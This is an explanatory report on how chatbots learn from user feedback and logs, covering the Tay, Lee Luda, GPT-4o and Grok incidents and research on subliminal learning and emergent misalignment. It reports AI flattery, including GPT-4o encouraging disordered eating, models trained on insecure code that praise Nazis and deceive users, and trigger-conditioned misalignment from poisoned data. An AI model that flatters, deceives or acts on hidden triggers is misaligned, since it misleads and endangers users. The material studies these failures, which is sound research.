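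| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

When the goal was to get hearts from users, Meta AI became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. It also learned to end conversations, because people tend to give a heart as a closing gesture. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart. The assistant asked about half as many follow-up questions, and one user who typed gibberish got a new farewell after each message. BlenderBot's replies had instead become quarrelsome when the goal was to keep people talking.

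Hearts also conflicted with safety, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. Filtering the heart data with a light safety classifier hardly reduced this bias. In tests, both versions trained on hearts broke safety rules slightly more often, in nearly 13% of cases compared with 11.4%. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known public case of a model too eager to please.

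### Using the words of a complaint

A heart or a joyful answer shows that a user was pleased, but a written complaint can explain what was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such comments in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M by labelling every user turn after the first in about a hundred conversations. More than half of the later turns contained feedback, mostly negative, such as a rephrased request or a correction.

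Praise was an unreliable sign of a good response. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for answering a request it should have refused, and in LMSYS many of them were encouraging it to go further. A model trained to repeat praised responses would learn from these exchanges too.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most in the logs, write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn a complaint. It wrote one set from the request and the complaint, and another from the request alone. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 answers of each kind and, for comparison, on new answers to random requests. The table gives the scores after training on WildChat for two benchmarks, MT-Bench, which has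 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

| New answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To criticised requests, without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
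| To criticised requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on the short questions and the worst of the three on the long WildBench requests. With LMSYS data, it helped only Vicuna on the short questions and again hurt both models on the long ones. This may be because WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. The complaints were also hard to find automatically. GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the feedback when it labelled whole conversations.

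Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the grading in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's comment. On 1,000 real cases, Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with the comment and 70% without it. For a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. Yet when a stronger Gemini model compared the two revisions, it usually chose the one written without the comment. Even when only the revision with the comment had fixed the problem, the stronger model chose that revision 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. The revisions written without the comment tended to improve the style, which seems to have influenced its choices.

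This could explain part of the earlier result, since a language model also graded MT-Bench and WildBench. But the real cases are weak evidence that the problems were fixed, because another automatic judge decided this, and its agreement with a human annotator was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.81 on answers into which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors, and there the comments also raised Gemini's success from 86.3% to 95.6%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions, not training, so they have not shown that a model would learn more from complaints than Liu and colleagues found. They also had to discard about half of the real comments because these expressed personal wishes, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan, rather than pointing out errors that the model should correct for everyone.

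### Turning the next message into a training signal

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that relies on the model's ability to answer better once it has seen the user's reaction. The method requires neither a rewritten answer nor a label. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for only YES or NO.

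The program takes the model's original answer and calculates the probability of each token twice, once as usual and once with the complaint added to the prompt. The training signal for a token is

A = log [p(token, having seen the next message) / p(token)]

where both probabilities also depend on the conversation and the answer so far. Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 60% at first and 6% after the complaint. (These numbers are invented.) Then A is log 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely. "YES" itself may keep its probability or gain some. If the user's next message is unrelated, such as a sum to work out, the two probabilities are nearly the same and the model hardly changes. Averaged over the model's possible answers, this training moves it towards the answers it would have given with hindsight.

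The researchers trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for containing feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Maths and coding (Arena-Hard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
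| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The selected conversations produced small but consistent gains, and even randomly chosen ones did little harm. Results for three other models were similar or weaker. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on general requests but lost 1.2 points on maths and coding.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the chatbot's answers in the same selected conversations, its score for general requests fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Those answers came from older OpenAI models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Complaints are therefore most useful in a training method that can make the model less likely to give a particular answer.

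None of the five tests measures safety, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish well-meant reactions from manipulative ones. If a user complains about a refusal, the model with hindsight may well comply, and training would then make the model more likely to comply. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that even praise for refusals carries a risk in this kind of training.

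### Who stays, who rates and who can judge

Data from a deployed chatbot depends on who uses it. Before BlenderBot 3's launch, Meta attracted a few users with advertisements, and they were much less hostile than those who arrived later. After press coverage of the launch, many conversations turned to divisive politics, Facebook and its chief executive. The 2.4% rate of inappropriate replies and the size of the adversarial group therefore partly reflect the publicity. The same chatbot could have produced quite different figures with another audience or on another web page.

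A user's departure is harder to interpret, because someone who gets a perfect answer may have no reason to write again. Kleine Buening and colleagues could not use about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations selected from WildChat because they ended after a single reply. In one test, Pang and colleagues counted a user's departure as a sign of a bad reply. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week, but people who already liked the assistant may simply have done both.

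Ratings also miss many satisfied users. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user often does nothing, and that some replies attract more reactions than others. In an invented example, 90% of users like a careful explanation but only one in a thousand of them gives it a heart, while 60% like a warm farewell and three in a thousand of them give it one. The farewell gets twice as many hearts, though fewer people liked it. Meta trained its model for predicting hearts on data that counted every reply without a heart as a negative example.

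More ratings would not help where users cannot tell whether an answer is right, as when customers in Kongsilp's simulation thanked the agent for its failures. User satisfaction is good evidence that a reply was polite, but very weak evidence that a medical dose in it was correct. Meta's heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so the team considered it useful only for improving tone and style.

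Meta handled consent and hostile users differently in its two projects. BlenderBot 3's users accepted terms that allowed Meta to publish their conversations, but they could untick a box to keep any conversation out. They agreed not to enter names, addresses or telephone numbers, and Meta also ran software to remove identifying details. For the heart experiments, Meta used de-identified conversations from its commercial assistant under the platform's general terms of service. The BlenderBot 3x team threw out good replies from conversations with abusive users. The Meta AI team kept adversarial examples in the heart data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them.

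## Three public failures: Tay, Lee Luda and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta published enough data about BlenderBot 3 for outsiders to check what it learned from the public, but for the best-known failures of released chatbots, outsiders have had to rely mostly on users' screenshots and the developers' own statements. OpenAI said that user feedback had probably contributed to GPT-4o's failure. It is uncertain whether Microsoft's Tay learned its offensive posts from its users, and the Korean chatbot Lee Luda did not learn from its users.

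### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Within about 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of which praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust or attacked feminists, and Microsoft took it offline. A week later the company accidentally put it back online during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis, then got stuck repeating one sentence, and Microsoft withdrew it again. Microsoft released its successor, Zo, in December.

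Two days after launching Tay, Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). It said that its developers had built in "a lot of filtering" and tested Tay with varied groups of users, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing this, but did not say what the vulnerability was. It had expected Tay to improve through contact with more people, but the post doesn't explain how Tay learned or say that learning caused the offensive tweets.

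Little more was public at the launch. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data, and that Tay would record conversations to tailor its language to each person. A program can do that by storing notes on each user, without training the network further.

At least four mechanisms could have produced the tweets. The simplest, a "repeat after me" function that let users dictate tweets, produced many of the worst ones. Those tweets are not evidence of learning, although nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the developers built the function or Tay somehow picked it up. Tay may also have imitated the tone of the messages it was answering, as DialoGPT did when it agreed with offensive Reddit comments, or reproduced text from its original training data. Only the fourth, an update to the model or its stored replies during those 16 hours, would mean that users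 had corrupted Tay in a lasting way.

*TayAndYou*, by the machine-learning researcher Smerity, argues that Tay's behaviour came from its original training data. One of Tay's witty replies was an exact copy of a reply somebody had posted a month earlier, and Smerity thought that most of the tweets that drew attention were near-copies. He did not count them, and his suggestion that Tay may not have learned online at all is a guess. On launch day, a reporter for MIT Technology Review got an ugly joke about rape after doing little more than mention Taylor Swift's music. This fits Smerity's view, but trolls might already have been at work by then. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. This answer didn't require the repeat function, but Tay could have learned it from innocent text, since "it was made up" is a harmless answer to many other questions.

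Later writers have been more certain than the evidence allows. Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020), in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, state as fact that Tay learned the phrases it repeated and added them to its vocabulary. They print four of its tweets, the last of which praises Hitler, and write that Tay went from the first, which calls humans "super cool", to the second, in which it hates everybody, "in minutes". By their own timestamps, those two tweets were more than twelve hours apart. Four tweets picked from 96,000 and sent to different people also can't establish a trend. Someone with access to the logs could look for one by comparing Tay's answers to the same harmless message early and late in the day.

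Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argued that Microsoft should have expected trouble. They define "learning software" as any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. In their view, such software is always vulnerable to this kind of trouble because its developers cannot know what it will do after release, and that ignorance does not excuse releasing it. They had published similar warnings in 2008 and 2011. They wanted developers to start in a controlled setting with volunteers, submit to the kind of independent review that universities require for experiments on people, and be open about what they do not know.

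They also thought that people should have monitored Tay for at least its first 24 hours, which would have kept every offensive tweet from the public. Those people would have had to approve each tweet before it appeared. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute, so at six seconds per tweet, ten people working at once could have kept up, and Microsoft could have afforded to pay them.

The argument depends on the assumption that Tay was changing as it talked. But Microsoft said in an early statement, quoted by Miller and colleagues, that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", a description that fits dictated or provoked replies at least as well as lasting changes. If users dictated or provoked the replies, the failure was even easier to foresee, because anyone can test a repeat function by typing a slur after "repeat after me". Microsoft would then be at fault for poor testing, which is a risk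 with any software, and we could learn little from Tay about training after deployment.

### Lee Luda

The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda (also written Iruda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. Within weeks it had more than 750,000 users. According to Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (2025), the trouble started a week after the launch with a post about sexual conversations with Luda on a forum used mostly by men. Users then shared hateful replies from the chatbot. The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021) reports that Luda also used a racial slur for Black people and said "Yuck, I really hate them" when someone asked about trans people. Scatter Lab defended the chatbot on 8 January 2021 and suspended it on 11 or 12 January (accounts differ).

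Scatter Lab had built Luda from private messages. People uploaded their conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, to the company's app Science of Love and paid to find out whether the other person was in love with them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of this app and an older one, without deleting or encrypting names, telephone numbers or addresses. It also found that Luda chose its replies from a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties.

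Luda was a retrieval system, and each of its replies was a message that a young woman had once written to someone. The database was too large to check by hand. Reading it nonstop at one message per second would take one person more than three years.

Scatter Lab relied on a list of banned words instead. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, said in an interview with a Korean newspaper (*Lee Lu-da 2.0*, Chea, 2021) that the company had run a six-month trial with about 2,000 people and banned violent and biased words that came up in their conversations. The list was not enough once 820,000 people were talking to Luda.

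A longer list of banned words would not have solved the problem, because "Yuck, I really hate them" contains no word that anyone would ban. The woman who typed it may have been writing about something like cockroaches, and it became hateful when Luda used it to answer a question about trans people. Oh finds it hard to believe that conversations between heterosexual couples are full of hatred towards homosexuality. Ordinary expressions of dislike, reused in this way, may explain some of the replies without such hatred, but they would not explain the racial slur, which somebody must have typed if the report is accurate. The company has never published the data, so nobody else can check.

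According to Oh, Luda did not learn from conversations after its release, so its users were not the source of the problem. Guides to "training" Luda for sexual conversations circulated on men's forums, but users who followed them could only steer individual conversations.

Users also reported that Luda revealed real names, bank accounts and addresses down to the flat number. Some users said Luda copied a former partner's way of talking when they mentioned the partner's pet name, according to Asia Economy's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues*. A retrieval system can leak a secret just by selecting a message that contains it, without having to memorise it first as a neural network would.

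How much leaked is disputed. Kim said that the company had removed "all the letters and numbers" from the database, and that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or contained blurred text. If he meant Latin letters and digits, names in Korean script would have remained. He may also have meant only the database of replies, whereas the regulator found that nothing had been removed from the training data. Firmer evidence comes from the code-sharing site GitHub, where Scatter Lab had posted samples of the conversations. The regulator found 22 first names and 34 places in 1,431 messages there. Cho reported in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* that the company admitted its automatic removal of names had missed some.

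On 28 April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations. It was the first time the regulator had punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information. The apps' terms had mentioned "new service development", but the regulator decided that users could not have guessed from this that their messages would become a chatbot's replies. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists the other violations, which included collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent and keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts.

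Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that in June 2025 a court in Seoul awarded users up to 400,000 won each. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised the data and that training a chatbot was scientific research, which would not have needed consent. Scatter Lab appealed.

Scatter Lab had already decided in January 2021 to discard Luda's database and model, according to Koo in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. But it would delete the conversations collected through its apps only if users asked. Seven months later, Kim said the company was asking the app's users for consent again, removing identifying details more strictly and having three people check whether a sentence was discriminatory. The new Luda would say only sentences that were not in the database. For example, it might turn "I'm still doing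 this" into "I'm working hard".

Luda 2.0 opened on 27 October 2022, as Lee reported in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. New wording should prevent the chatbot from repeating a private message word for word, although a reworded message can still reveal a fact. The new consent also doesn't cover the other person in each conversation, a gap Oh points out in the old system. That person never used the app and had no way of knowing that someone had uploaded the conversation.

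### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday the company had concluded that the new version was too agreeable. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement. ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

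OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the developers had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025), a programmer who follows the industry closely, called it "relatively thin" and compared the longer second explanation to a good engineering report on an outage. The second explanation said the update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

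A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan, and the training program scores two possible replies by

total = (1 − w) × main score + w × approval score

where w is the weight on users' approval. The candid reply has a main score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.6, while the flattering reply has 0.6 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own.) With w at 0.25, the candid reply wins by 0.75 to 0.68. With w at 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The lead changes hands at 0.4, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more common.

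By the same arithmetic, changes that seem harmless one at a time can fail together. If two new rewards each take a quarter of the weight, and both favour flattery as strongly as the approval score does, the candid reply still scores higher when the developers test either reward alone, but scores lower when they add both. OpenAI likewise reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, though memory and fresher data are not rewards and would affect the model in some other way.

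This failure can happen without trolls. The person with the business plan is sincerely pleased by the praise and gives it a thumbs up, perhaps months before the business fails. The simulated trolls in earlier experiments could be detected because their labels disagreed with everyone else's, but here the users agree with each other. A filter for unreliable raters would miss the problem, and might even discard ratings from the few people who prefer criticism.

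OpenAI's tests had much the same weakness. Before the release, the company let a small number of users try the new version and measured their ratings, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it, but people who reward flattery in training will also reward it in a test, so their approval could not reveal the problem. The automatic tests looked good too, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

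The update clearly caused the change, since the behaviour came with it and stopped when OpenAI restored the old version. It is much less certain which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part", and neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared. Meta's experiment with hearts, which included a version trained without them, is better evidence that such ratings change a model's behaviour. User ratings are not the only possible cause, since Olmo 3 became more sycophantic during preference training, when the better and worse answers came from other models.

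OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when trial users are happy. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each release, let volunteers try some new versions early, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is hard to account for because users give a thumbs up within seconds, and the company may never learn how a piece of advice turned out.

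### Grok

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. In a statement on X on 12 July, xAI attributed the posts to a change in the software around the language model, not to the model itself. For about 16 hours, the change had given Grok old instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When users posted extremist remarks, Grok replied in kind. The incident resembled Tay's, but xAI's explanation did not involve learning. The company said it had removed the instructions.

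If this account is right, Grok's users influenced its replies only through the posts it was reading and did not change the network, so filtering its later training data would not have helped. Developers can correct instructions within hours, but changing what a model learned in training requires more training or a return to an older version. Instructions and training are less separate than xAI's statement suggests, however, because instructions can only bring out what a model is already able to write, and Grok had learned to write such remarks somewhere. OpenAI's first remedy for GPT-4o also involved both, using new instructions to reduce a fault that OpenAI attributed to training.

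As with Tay, the developer's account is the public's only source for the cause. Tay may have failed in much the same way as Grok, by mirroring hostile messages without learning from them.

### What a case report can prove

A single confirmed case shows that a failure is possible, even in a product that a large company has tested, and is enough to refute a claim that a safeguard always works. Scatter Lab's list of banned words and OpenAI's trial with users each failed at least once.

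Screenshots cannot show how often a chatbot fails. Oh cites a report that Luda held 80 million conversations in its first days. If it had failed in one conversation in a million, there would have been 80 failures, four times the 20 screenshots Kim mentioned. If it had failed in one in a thousand, there would have been 80,000, and newspapers might have printed the same 20. As Cho, Kim and colleagues observe in *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (2022), people try things out on chatbots and post the replies to show off, so the most striking examples spread. Estimating the failure rate requires a sample of all the replies, like the one Meta used for BlenderBot 3.

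Public cases are also a biased sample of failures. Anyone can recognise praise for Hitler, but a chatbot that gives slightly worse advice to people who like being agreed with may never make the news. GPT-4o's flattery became public because it was so exaggerated that users made fun of it. A milder version could have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

Establishing what caused a failure requires a comparison, and none is public for Tay, Luda or Grok. The companies that could make one have an interest in the result, because blaming attackers or a faulty instruction implies that the product itself is sound. Scatter Lab's case is the best documented because a regulator could demand to see the data, but the regulator was investigating privacy, so the origin of Luda's hateful replies remains unexplained. To establish the cause for Tay, Microsoft would need to publish the logs and run the saved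 model on the same messages with and without whatever Tay stored or learned on Twitter.

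## What models learn beyond the visible content of their training text

Developers who filter training text with word lists, classifiers or human reviewers assume that a careful reader could tell what each example will teach a model. The filters in earlier experiments failed mostly because they misclassified the text. Since 2025, researchers have found cases where even a perfect reading of the examples would not reveal what they teach. Models have picked up a preference for owls from lists of numbers, and broadly harmful behavior from faulty computer code.

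### A liking for owls, learned from numbers

In subliminal learning, a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" model by training on text the teacher wrote that is unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told the teacher that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 answers that contained only numbers and separators, and fine-tuned the student on them. The student was a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats. They then asked it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and counted the answers that mentioned cats.

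In the original study, a student model whose teacher preferred owls chose owls about 60% of the time, according to 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview with one of the study's authors. Nief and colleagues tested several animals with Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. It mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a model that preferred wolves.

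The effect depended heavily on the system prompt, the instruction at the start of each conversation. When this prompt identified the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers. A student trained with Qwen's usual prompt and tested without a system prompt mentioned them in about 13%.

The numbers probably contain no hidden meaning. Evans points out that models from different companies learn much the same associations from the internet, so a coded reference to owls should work on all of them. But in the original experiments, the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer depends on a few positions in the lists, where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Excluding these positions from training mostly prevents the transfer.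 According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the teacher's text also destroys the signal.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) outlines its core. Let the teacher and student start with the same weights, and let training change the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. Suppose that the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this change with the teacher's is

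Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs the student is copying. The topic of those outputs doesn't matter.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Both weights start at 0. The model's liking for owls is a, and the number it writes is a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, so the teacher writes 1. The student is then trained only to write 1. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises them equally and stops when each is 0.5. The student now likes owls half as much as its teacher. In a model where the liking for owls is a − b instead, the same training would leave that liking at 0.

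The theorem covers only one training step from the shared starting weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studies longer training, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits normally. The student started with the same weights but saw only images of random noise, and learned to match three extra teacher outputs that don't represent any digit. It then correctly identified 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% by guessing.

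The student's training steps pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, the student still learned to match the extra outputs, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. A developer could use this method only for a trait they already know about and can measure.

A teacher and student do not strictly need to share a starting point for a preference to pass between them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models on number lists and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control and, in those cases, its typical gain over its own control.

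| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer between unrelated models is real but usually tiny, and the strongest cases often came after so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Conversation logs contain only text, so this method matters mainly to companies that train one model directly on another's probabilities.

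Researchers disagree about how common subliminal learning is in ordinary training. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at a certain number of added weights and vanished when they trained the whole network. Tang and colleagues found the effect when training a whole network, but that network had only 160 million parameters.

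### A chatbot's own replies in its logs

Nobody has tested subliminal learning on logs of real conversations, so any claim that it matters there is an inference. These logs contain a chatbot's own replies, and developers often use them to train a successor built from the same base model. Suppose a company withdraws a version that flatters users, restores the previous version, and later trains the restored version on conversations recorded while the flattering one was online. Even if the company first deletes every flattering reply, the remaining replies, on topics such as baking and tax returns, still come from a closely related model. By the argument above, they could make the restored version more flattering, although no reader would find flattery in them. The users' own messages would not have this effect.

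*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. The researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, which the original model did correctly only 27.3% of the time. They then had the teacher answer thousands of everyday instructions and removed anything that mentioned counting letters or spelling. A student trained on 11,000 of these answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time, or 59.8% in a variant that trained fewer parts of the network. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

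The effect would probably be weaker in real logs because they often mix replies from several versions of a chatbot, while the experiments used a single teacher with one strong trait. Many developers also train on replies from another company's chatbot, for example by training a Qwen model on the ChatGPT replies in WildChat, so the teacher and student do not start from the same model. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between unrelated models when the requests cover a broad range of subjects, as they do in logs.

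Evans told 80,000 Hours about a case at Google in which Gemini models had a habit of denying that the year was 2026 when users said so. The habit passed to another, separately trained Gemini model even though the developers had filtered out examples of it. Evans suspects that the filters missed subtle associations in the text, rather than that this was true subliminal learning. Google DeepMind's post *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* gives several explanations. One, similar to Evans's, is that some examples show a trait too mildly for a filter to detect. Another is that a model in training infers what kind of assistant would have written all of the data and becomes that assistant.

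### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

The idea that a model infers a character from its training data comes largely from work on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples causes broad bad behaviour. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on requests for code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave malicious advice and deceived people in conversations unrelated to code. Evans says that the people the team asked to predict the outcome beforehand did not expect it.

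Two control datasets helped locate the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough. The model became malicious when the examples showed an assistant tricking an unsuspecting user. A filter that checks only the replies could not distinguish the harmful dataset from the educational one.

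*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found more misalignment on all six of its tests. The rate rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on a test of truthfulness and 13.4 on a general alignment test. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure and secure code in four models from OpenAI and Alibaba, and alignment fell in all four after training on insecure code. But the effect varies a lot, and one team found none in another Alibaba model, Qwen3-32B. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more (correlation −0.60), although this may only mean that they are more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

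In Evans's explanation, a model learns during pre-training to imitate every kind of writer on the internet, including trolls and villains. Later training teaches it to play one character, the helpful assistant. If new examples show the assistant writing sneaky code, the model has to adjust that character. It tends to make the character malicious in general, because malicious people are common in its training data and people who are kind and honest about everything except Python are very rare.

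Two later studies support this account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found the effect under many conditions, including reinforcement learning on models that reason in writing before they answer. Evans reports that some of these models wrote that they needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn the bad behaviour without the general malice if the training also penalises other changes. Without that penalty, the model learns the malicious solution because that solution reaches a lower loss and is less affected by small disturbances.

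Ordinary human writing can cause milder problems. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that GPT-4o gave slightly incoherent and misaligned responses after only five to ten steps of fine-tuning on harmless text written by people. An internal version without safety training already recommended suicide to users unprompted, and fine-tuning on harmless human data made this worse.

### Harmless examples that add up to a harmful lesson

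A reviewer who understands security could find the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, but Evans and his colleagues also produced misalignment from data with no bad examples. They trained a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's life, such as a taste for Wagner's music, none of which identifies him on its own. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views, although the training data contained no politics. Evans points out that a filter that judges each example separately might not flag any of them. In another experiment, about 200 questions and answers with outdated bird names made a model behave as if it were living in the 19th century, including in its views about women. The bird names do not have this effect on every model.

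Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, made a model misaligned by training it to express bad taste, such as saying that its favourite music was out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on a matching dataset of popular tastes did not have this effect.

Mixing clean data with bad data can hide a problem from developers instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when asked to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembles the training code, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Some misalignment appeared with as little as 5% insecure code.

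The trigger can be an innocuous topic. Another model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. It answered general questions normally, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip.

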